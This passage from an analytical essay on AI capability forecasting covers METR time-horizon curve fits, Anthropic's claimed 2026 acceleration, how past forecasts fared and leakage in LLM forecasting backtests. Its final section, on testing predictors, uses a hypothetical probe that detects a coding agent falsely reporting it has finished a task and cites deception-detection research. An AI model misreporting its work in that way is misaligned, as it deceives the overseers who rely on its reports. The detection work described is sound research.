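| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None |

Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. According to the reanalysis, the intervals are also too narrow because it treats the human task times as exact.

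Two curves can nearly agree about the past and still differ greatly later. Suppose that after t years the horizon has doubled 3t times on one curve and 2.6t + 0.2t² times on the other. Both curves give six doublings after two years, and before then their horizons never differ by more than 15%, whereas METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. After six years the curves give 18 and 22.8 doublings, so their predicted horizons differ by a factor of 28.

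The power law can describe growth slower or faster than exponential, and fitting it to the data ruled out slower growth. The reanalysis also included a curve that reaches an infinite horizon on a particular date. The estimate of that date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

A METR researcher replied that METR has results going back to 2019 and that several of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. When the reanalysis added the older results, the four curves still fitted about equally well. However, the older models produced a visible bend in the record that no single smooth curve followed closely. Two straight lines joined at a break might fit better, but the reanalysis did not test this.

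METR's staff also disputed a second claim, that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. The reanalysis at first said that METR measures horizons for tasks of typical difficulty for their length. METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to measuring horizons for tasks chosen at random, which may be much harder, and the reanalysis's author withdrew that description. A statistician who works with METR had built a model similar to the reanalysis's, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. According to the reanalysis, this dispute changes the forecast dates by only about a year, less than the choice of curve does.

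The same choice largely determines a well-known forecast by the AI Futures Project, which models when AI will first be able to automate coding. One of the model's parameters sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. METR's Kwa says that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it with.

The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling takes more or less time than the last. Going from a 12-hour horizon to 125 years of work takes about 14 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and the rest take equally long, the total is just under five years. With the same first doubling, the total falls to about two years and seven months if each takes 10% less time than the last, and rises to almost ten years if each takes 10% more.

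### Anthropic's claimed bend of April 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reported that the company's own models had begun to improve faster. Anthropic based this on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch's.

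Anthropic plotted the scores of its own models against time and kept only those that set a new record. It fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen break date and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the results for each break. With the break at Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was about 2. At Opus 4.5 the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and at Opus 4.6 from 15.7 to 67.4. The last figure is so high because the only later model, Mythos Preview, came just two months after Opus 4.6, so an error of one point in its score changes the later slope by about 6 points a year.

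Anthropic reported all three ratios, which is much better than choosing one, but all three depend heavily on the same last point. One point isn't enough to distinguish a faster rate of progress from a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, because either would put Mythos Preview above the old line.

There is better evidence that Mythos Preview was above the line at all. In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, which put it five months ahead of the trend. If the eight models were evenly spaced in time and their typical scatter around the line was less than about 1.9 points, a gap of 5.8 points would fall outside the usual 95% range for a ninth model. Anthropic describes the earlier trend as steady, so scatter that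 small is plausible. But Anthropic introduced the measure in the same document as the model that seemed to break the trend, so the test was not fixed beforehand.

Anthropic ran a walk-forward check. For each earlier release, it recalculated the whole index from the data available on that date and checked whether the new model would have seemed to break the trend at the time. If most new models look like breaks when they come out, another apparent break is unsurprising. Anthropic gives no separate figures for this check, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and methods.

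Even a perfect result would have been limited evidence, because the check could cover only about five releases. There were eight earlier models, and at least three were needed to establish a trend. If none of the five releases gave a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 45% by the zero-failure formula.

The error bars on the scores may also be too narrow. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. These samples overlap so much that, for a simple average, the results vary only about half as much as they would with a fresh set of benchmarks. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the correct error bars could be about twice as wide. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty. Few of the benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model as capable as Mythos Preview precisely.

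Anthropic cares about the bend because AI that speeds up AI research could create a feedback loop. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. The company concluded that AI had not caused this bend, mainly because the researchers behind the gains it could identify said in interviews that AI had not helped them much. It could not publish the details. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. These arguments may be right, but nobody can test them by rerunning the previous year without AI assistants.

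### What later models added

Each later model let Anthropic test the bend on data that had not existed when it devised the measure. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only about 1 point above the earlier trend. It belongs to a different product line and scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and did not affect the slope ratio.

The ratios also did not change after the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calculated its score from 11 evaluations instead of the 25 used for earlier launches and got 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview on the same 11. Only a model that sets a record can change the ratio, which is a weakness of the measure. If Anthropic had released only on-trend models for the next four months, none would have beaten Mythos Preview's score, and the reported ratio would still have been as high as 4.3.

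Claude Mythos 5 set a record in June, with a score of 161.3. Anthropic found that this score was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview's had been. If gains had been compounding from one model to the next, the gap should have grown. Anthropic concluded that there had been one jump, followed by progress at the old rate.

Simple extrapolation supports this reading but does not prove it. The table starts from Mythos Preview's score of 158.9 and projects later scores at the old trend's rate and at the two steeper rates that correspond to the ratios of 1.86 and 4.3.

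| Model | Measured score (95% interval) | At 13.6 points a year | At 28.8 points a year | At 67.4 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 161.3 | 163.9 | 170.5 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | 162.9 | 167.4 | 178.9 |

The old rate predicts Mythos 5's score almost exactly, and the steepest rate is clearly wrong. The middle rate predicts a score inside the interval for Mythos 5 but just outside the one for Opus 5. If the intervals were twice as wide, both predictions would fall well inside them. The comparison is also approximate, because Anthropic recalculates all the scores with each release.

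Anthropic did not count Opus 5 as a record, although its score of 162.1 was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured, because it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic had counted Mythos 5, whose interval overlaps with that of Mythos Preview. Counting Opus 5 would probably have weakened the case for acceleration, since it scored only 0.8 points more than a model released six weeks earlier. The choice therefore does not seem to have favoured Anthropic's conclusion, but a rule written in advance would have made it unnecessary. Opus 5 was also the first model in its line to score above the old trend, and Anthropic called the picture inconclusive.

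In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to speed up the company's research as "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated that model's research abilities as equal to or slightly better than those of Mythos 5.1. It again found no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI.

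That conclusion came into question in November, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not confidently say its threshold had not been crossed. The estimate was mainly for another internal model, though he describes the two models as reasonably close in ability.

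Progress can stay steady even when AI contributes a lot to it. Anthropic treats the absence of acceleration as good evidence that AI is not speeding up its progress. But research usually gets harder as the easier discoveries run out, so progress might have slowed without help from AI. A straight trend line could therefore result from growing difficulty and growing AI assistance roughly cancelling out. Separating the two effects would require knowing how fast progress would have been without AI assistance, which can't be learned from the historical record.

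### Breaks found by looking for them

Epoch AI had claimed an earlier break. Using data up to December 2025, its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on its index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of 8. Unlike Anthropic's measure, the index covers the best models from all companies. Epoch AI chose the April 2024 date using the same scores it used to measure the speedup.

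A break in the trend has to pass a stricter test if its date was chosen by looking at the data. Suppose progress follows a straight line, and the scores scatter around it independently with normally distributed errors. If a researcher tests for a change of slope at a date fixed beforehand, she will find a change of more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time by chance. If she instead tests every date in the middle 70% of a long record and reports the strongest result, it will exceed that threshold up to 19% of the time. To get back to 5%, she has to require a change of about 2.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time at a date fixed beforehand.

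The penalty is smaller than for a search through unrelated indicators because neighbouring dates give nearly the same result. But it is calculated as if the errors were independent, which is doubtful for AI models. A good discovery raises the scores of every model that later uses it, so the record can stay above or below its long-run trend for years. Convincing bends then appear much more often than they would with independent errors, even when the underlying rate never changes.

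Later results are stronger evidence for Epoch's break than the original fit is. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025. At the old rate of about 8 points a year, the best score in September 2026 would have been between 158 and 159. At the new rate, it would have been about 166. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model that month, scored 167. This test is only partly prospective, because Epoch's original data included the last months of 2025, but the faster rate clearly continued after that data ended.

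METR's doubling time, measured on different tasks, has also been shorter since 2024, so the faster progress is unlikely to be an artifact of one benchmark. But both results measure the same speed-up, which may have a single cause, so they don't show how long such speed-ups last or when to expect another.

Whatever lifted Anthropic's models above their own trend in April did not noticeably speed up the industry as a whole. With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score across all companies had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is no faster than its earlier estimate.

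### The same problem over two million years

Economists who study growth over the very long run have far more years of data, but hardly more turning points. The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, to estimates of world output over two million years. Output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before, but the record contains only two such changes. Hanson suggested that another might come within a century and cut the economy's doubling time from years to days, though he called the evidence weak.

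David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fits a different curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the curve's basic form, output Y grows at the rate sY^(1+B), where s and B are constants. B is above zero, so a larger economy grows by a larger percentage each year. If B is 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 20 years, infinitely many doublings will take about 68 years in total. After adding random shocks, Roodman got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He saw this as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable, and did not take the date literally.

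Both curves fit the broad record, as the four curves did for METR's data, but they predict different futures. Hanson's implies steady growth until something starts a new period, while Roodman's implies growth that keeps accelerating. World growth has slowed since the 1960s, which fits steady growth better, though a few slow decades could be bad luck even if Roodman's curve is right. The earliest figures are weak evidence for either curve, because nobody measured output at the time and researchers reconstruct it largely from population estimates.

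## How have published forecasts of AI capability fared?

In early 2025 several groups published forecasts of what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Most got the rough size of the gains right, but they were too high for SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and too low for cybersecurity tasks, METR's time horizon and the revenue of AI companies.

A forecast can be scored fairly only if it was published before the outcome and a measurement can settle it. Pimpale and colleagues made such forecasts for three benchmarks in February 2025. The website AI Digest had collected forecasts from 421 people over the previous winter, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the medians with the outcomes. In March, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported the trend in METR's time horizon. In April, the AI Futures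 Project published AI 2027, a scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027 with many checkable figures.

Apart from SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts cover four benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from cybersecurity contests, and OSWorld has 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the performance of the code a model starts with, and a score of 1 matches that of a human expert.

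| Forecast | Date made | Predicted | Outcome | Predicted minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | February 2025 | 87% | 80.9% | +6 points |
| Cybench, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | February 2025 | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | February 2025 | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points |
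| Cybench, end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey) | Winter 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14 billion |
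| 50% time horizon, November 2025 (METR's trend, extended) | March 2025 | About 150 minutes | 320 minutes | −170 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | +10.5 points |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, end of 2025 (AI 2027) | April 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | −$2 billion |

### What the backtest had promised

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on the assumption that the best model's rating R on a public comparison site rises linearly with release date t, so R = a + bt. They also assumed that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve in the rating, 1 / (1 + e^−(c + dR)). Combining the formulas gives an S-shaped curve in time, the same shape they used to predict scores directly from release dates. Using ratings let them fit the S-shape to more data, because they could include all the models and not just the record-setters. In the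 backtest, this reduced the error from 0.125 to 0.095.

The forecasts also depend on how much effort goes into the agent, the software that lets a model use tools. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a simple agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62.2%. The forecasts of 87% and 66% are for the best agents. A separate forecast of 54% is for simple agents, and scoring it would require running the same simple agent with the models available in January 2026.

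Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench, where the score covers 39 of the 40 tasks. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was therefore 6 points too high, or 4 points using the 85% figure given elsewhere in the same paper. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. The RE-Bench comparison is slightly unfair to the forecast, which relied on METR's results for eight models, because METR had not tried hard to get the best performance from those models.

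Pimpale and colleagues assumed that RE-Bench scores could not exceed 1.67, so their error of 0.40 is 24% of the scale. The root-mean-square error of the three forecasts is then 0.17, nearly twice the 0.095 from the backtest. If errors were independent and normally distributed with a typical size of 0.095, three forecasts would have a root-mean-square error this large about 2% of the time. Errors from the same year are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance is probably higher.

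There were good reasons to expect larger errors than the backtest showed. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts looked 11 months ahead. The backtest also used question-and-answer benchmarks rather than agent tasks. Nearly all the models in the data came from before companies trained models to reason at length. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this change might make their forecasts too low, but the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was not too low.

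They also estimated that a model would reach an RE-Bench score of 1 in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A model passed that score about a year before the estimated date. This was inside the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

A single model release can change whether a forecast looks too high or too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 60% on Cybench. Judging by Anthropic's models alone, the forecast of 66% would have looked slightly too high in October 2025, but by the end of November it was 16 points too low.

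### The survey of 421 people

Respondents to AI Digest's survey were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their benchmark forecasts were good. On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, their median forecasts had a root-mean-square error of about 12 points. Predicting no change from the scores when the survey opened would have given an error of about 41 points.

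People who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. New information had a more visible effect. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its model o3 with much higher scores, and later answers were generally higher, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The results also depended on which scores the survey counted. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the survey did not accept o3's reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because that figure counted the best of five attempts.

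On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the survey made almost the same errors as Pimpale and colleagues' curve. Their forecasts were close, at 88% and 87% on one benchmark and 62% and 66% on the other, but both started from the same public scores, so they could easily be wrong together. They disagreed much more about RE-Bench, for which the survey's 1.1 was nearly exact. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Best normalized RE-Bench score at end of 2025* (2024) shows an estimate of 0.933 from 16 forecasters.

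The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified may be due more to the benchmark than to the models. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses had estimated that only 5% to 10% of problems had errors. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems. If those problems can't be solved without having seen the answers, a model that hasn't seen them can score at most about 84%, which is below all three forecasts in the table. This limit is not strict, because some models did solve problems of this kind, apparently with the help of leaked answers. Even so, forecasters needed to predict the quality of the test as well as that of the models.

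For Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to withhold high scores, since such scores would suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks. Others had judged the tasks to be hard without extrapolating from earlier scores.

The survey's forecasts were less accurate on questions that were not about benchmarks. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in each of four areas. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but that average covers only three questions. The fourth forecast, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.

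Respondents also underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

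### METR's trend since March 2025

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models and found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending the trend, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month between late 2028 and early 2031. It is too early to check that projection, but the trend also implies values for earlier dates.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes in the original paper and 60 minutes when METR remeasured it on a revised set of tasks in January 2026. Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a doubling every seven months, that is about 1.3 doublings, so its predicted horizon is 60 × 2^1.3, or about 150 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes on the revised tasks, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. With a doubling every four months, the prediction would have been about 280 minutes.

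The outcome therefore fits the faster rate better, but the comparison is less decisive than the interval suggests. METR's March 2026 correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its estimate would fall to 256 minutes and the lower limit to about 136, so the interval would include the 150 minutes predicted by the seven-month trend. The starting value, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, is also uncertain. If it was twice the estimate, the seven-month trend would predict about 300 minutes.

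Kwa and colleagues had said in the paper that the trend might have sped up in 2024. They deserve some credit for the warning, but less than for a forecast, because their headline projection used the slower rate. Researchers who mention two rates can't claim success for whichever one turns out to be right.

### AI 2027, graded by its own writers

AI 2027, AI Futures Project's own scenario, describes AI systems that take over coding and then progress to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates that, overall, events had moved at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace.

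The AI Futures Project got 0.65 by grouping the 15 quantitative predictions by subject and averaging the groups. The individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. These figures are higher largely because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The project prefers the lower figure, even though it makes the project's own forecasts look less accurate, because it regards computing power as a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do. At a pace of 0.65, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months, so the events set in January 2027 would begin in late 2027. At 0.84, they would begin around May 2027.

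Their worst benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it had reached only 74.5% by then and was still below 85% at the end of the year.

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is scored, so the version has to be chosen beforehand. METR's measurements at 80% success rose 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model behind the scenario, which would make the forecast almost perfect. But the graph that the AI Futures Project originally published contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and the measurements rose only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. A strict scorer would use the published graph because readers saw it, while someone judging the underlying model would use the central run.

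The scenario's financial forecasts had mixed results. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, but its valuation did not reach $500 billion until October 2025, while the scenario had companies reaching that value in June. One of the graders later wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast.

One of the lowest grades was for how much AI speeds up research on AI software. It was low mostly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, not because the speed-up grew slowly after that. The scenario has the speed-up reaching 1.9 by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was about the same. If the two figures measure the same thing, progress that looked well behind the forecast in early 2026 had caught up by the end of the year. But METR's estimate is uncertain, so the match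 may be partly luck.

Another forecast may never be scored. The model behind the scenario predicted an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but METR has few or no tasks that would take a person that long.

During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for full automation of coding to 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his to the early 2030s. The median date on Metaculus for a "weakly general" AI system also moved later, to August 2028 as of July 2026. These revisions don't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong, because the events have not happened and the original dates could still turn out closer.

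### Older contests and expert panels

Earlier forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model in June 2022 to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored about 50%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger contest, held between June and October 2022, in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in general. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The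 two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress on MATH and on two tests of knowledge and reading. The organisers had hoped to learn whether short-term accuracy could help to judge long-term forecasts, such as the chance of human extinction, but the groups' similar results give no reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts over the other's.

The institute now surveys a standing panel, which has made the same kind of error. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a regularly updated set of competition programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems. Because the question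 counts the best score on any set, the outcome can't be lower than 33%, a level reached about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that between mid-2025 and spring 2026 the same panel raised its expectations of AI's effects on society. People who keep underestimating progress ought to revise upwards, but the new forecasts extend 20 years ahead, so nobody can score them soon.

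Raising every new forecast would not reliably correct for this record. It would have helped with MATH, Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro, made little difference to FrontierMath, and made all three forecasts for SWE-bench Verified worse. Past misses also vary too much in size to suggest a standard correction.

### Few independent outcomes

The table lists 12 forecasts, but they cover far fewer separate events. Three rows concern SWE-bench Verified. Five depend on Claude Opus 4.5, whose results are used for the year-end scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench and for the time horizon. Most of the others also reflect how well training models to reason at length worked, which was the main surprise of the period. Someone who guessed that one development correctly would have done well on many of the questions, but could still be wrong about the next development.

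People also remember the forecasters who succeeded. Kokotajlo is well known partly for a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the post's date could take it for a roughly accurate history of the following four years. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it. Nobody has counted how many people published similar predictions in 2021 that turned out badly, so it is hard to know how much weight to give his success.

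The 2025 survey gives a better measure, because it ranked everyone who took part. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. If these three were the only staff who entered and ranks were random, all three would finish in the top tenth about once in a thousand times. But the published ranks include only staff who agreed to be named, and colleagues who discuss AI every day are likely to give similar answers. The result is good evidence that this group understood where AI was heading in 2025 better than most respondents did, but it covers only about ten questions from one year.

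Prizes for the best forecaster add to the problem. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted to structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance of getting each one right.

Some forecasters publish their failures too. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A complete record is much more useful than a few famous successes, but a hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret without a probability for each prediction. That rate would be impressive if the predictions had all seemed unlikely when they were made, but poor if they had all seemed nearly certain.

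Grading by the forecaster, or by an interested reader, also leaves room for judgement. The forum post *Situational Awareness* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay of the same name that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Only the "clearly wrong" verdict describes a settled outcome, because "on track" is itself a forecast. The post does list what evidence would change each verdict.

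Benchmark scores may not measure what people want to know, even when forecasts of them are exact. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy, with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas research at an AI company involves millions of lines of code. The survey's almost perfect forecast for RE-Bench is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be able to do that research. Scores also diverged from commercial results in 2025, when SWE-bench Verified scores rose less than forecasters expected and revenue grew much more than they expected.

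### Language models as forecasters

Several papers claim that language models can forecast as well as skilled humans. If so, they could produce thousands of forecasts cheaply. Most of these claims are based on backtests, which use questions whose outcomes are already known. The choice of questions can reveal the answers, and Paleka and colleagues describe several other ways answers can leak.

When a model is tested on past events, its training data may already contain the outcomes. Researchers usually try to avoid this by asking about events after the developer's stated training cut-off, but that date is not always reliable. A version of GPT-4o gave its cut-off as October 2023 and responded that it had no information about a meeting that year between Presidents Biden and Xi. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November.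 The press had discussed a November meeting in October, so the model may have guessed. A model's standing instructions can also contain facts from after its cut-off. The instructions for one version of Claude reportedly included who had become president in January 2025, although its training data ended in November 2024.

Search engines leak information about later events in two ways. First, they may return a page under the wrong date. A search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, produced a page supposedly from January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Filters can catch many such pages. Second, later events affect the ranking of results, so a model can infer what will matter even when the pages themselves are old. This effect is much harder to remove. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December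 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

A model can also copy human forecasts. Users of the prediction site Manifold began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model trained on their probabilities and arguments, or able to look them up, could match the crowd without any forecasting ability of its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it.

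The questions may also be unlike those anyone would ask in practice. One collection, generated from later news reports, includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that more than 90% of the questions in that collection are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand. In another collection, about half of the 6,402 questions come from a single database of armed conflicts and follow a few templates.

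They do not show how much any published score would fall without these leaks. Asking only about events after a model's release prevents it from recalling the outcomes from training, though updates to its instructions could still reveal them. Asking about events that have not happened yet also prevents leaks through search dates and the choice of questions, although a model can still copy the crowd's forecasts.

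Metaculus has run tournaments that compare forecasting bots with professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot-makers entered programs that forecast 348 open questions, and ten professionals answered 96 of the same questions. The forum post *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of four consecutive quarters, with a negative score meaning the bots did worse than the professionals.

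| Quarter | Bots compared with professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The bots trailed in every quarter, and the gap showed no sign of closing even though the underlying models improved a great deal over the year. The gap appeared to widen, but this may be chance, because the intervals overlap and the questions and entrants changed each quarter. According to the same post, professionals still led each individual bot on Metaculus's newer leaderboard.

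## How should a claimed predictor be tested before anyone relies on it?

Two fictional claims, which resemble real ones, show how to test a predictor. In the first, a company says its probe detects when its coding agent lies, with an AUROC of 0.97. In the second, a research group says it can predict jumps in AI capability by counting the hard tasks that leading models usually fail but solve at least once in 100 attempts. When this count rises steeply, the group warns that a jump will follow within six months, and it says such warnings would have preceded all four jumps since 2023. The same nine steps can test both claims.

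### Before the test

The company should first state what the probe detects and where it works. "Lies" could mean statements the agent believes to be false, attempts to mislead someone, or reports that contradict what the agent did. A testable claim would be that the probe flags this agent's false reports that it has finished a task. The research group has to name its benchmarks, the size of gain that counts as a jump, and the day each six-month period starts. Otherwise it could count any quarter of good AI progress as a correct forecast.

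At a workshop in February 2026, about 25 researchers considered 15 principles for detecting deception and treated five as essential, according to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026). Under those five, researchers should specify what they want to detect, explain how they know the labels are correct, describe the inputs they tested, state the assumptions their method depends on, and report how well it works outside its training data. None of the five requires researchers to count the versions they tried or fix a threshold in advance, although neglecting either can make a useless predictor look good.

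The number of indicators tried matters a great deal for the early warning. If a warning is in force half the time, a useless indicator has a one in 16 chance of covering all four past jumps. If the group tried 40 unrelated, useless indicators, the chance that at least one would cover all four is 92%. Such searches now take little effort. EleutherAI, an AI research group, reports that two of its researchers produced and tested about 290 lie detectors in roughly a month, with coding agents doing much of the work.

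Next, the developers should freeze everything that affects the result, including the weights, the threshold and the rules for leaving out data. They can publish a fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, an entry in a 2026 lie-detection contest, comes with its threshold and a fingerprint. Al Zami and colleagues froze their plan in advance for the same contest, where their main detector would have come 16th with an average of 0.657. A simpler version that also used the models' written reasoning averaged 0.799 on the same eight test datasets, enough for third place. If they had chosen their main detector after seeing the scores, they could have reported 0.799 as their main result.

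Researchers testing a predictor should also say beforehand what result would count as failure, because people can explain away almost any disappointing result afterwards. Al Zami and colleagues set six tests that compared their role-play direction with directions built from randomly chosen characters, and they reported failing two. They could easily have presented one of the failures as a success, because their direction had an AUROC of 0.912 on false denials of knowledge. But the top 2.5% of the random directions scored above 0.938.

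### Baselines and held-out cases

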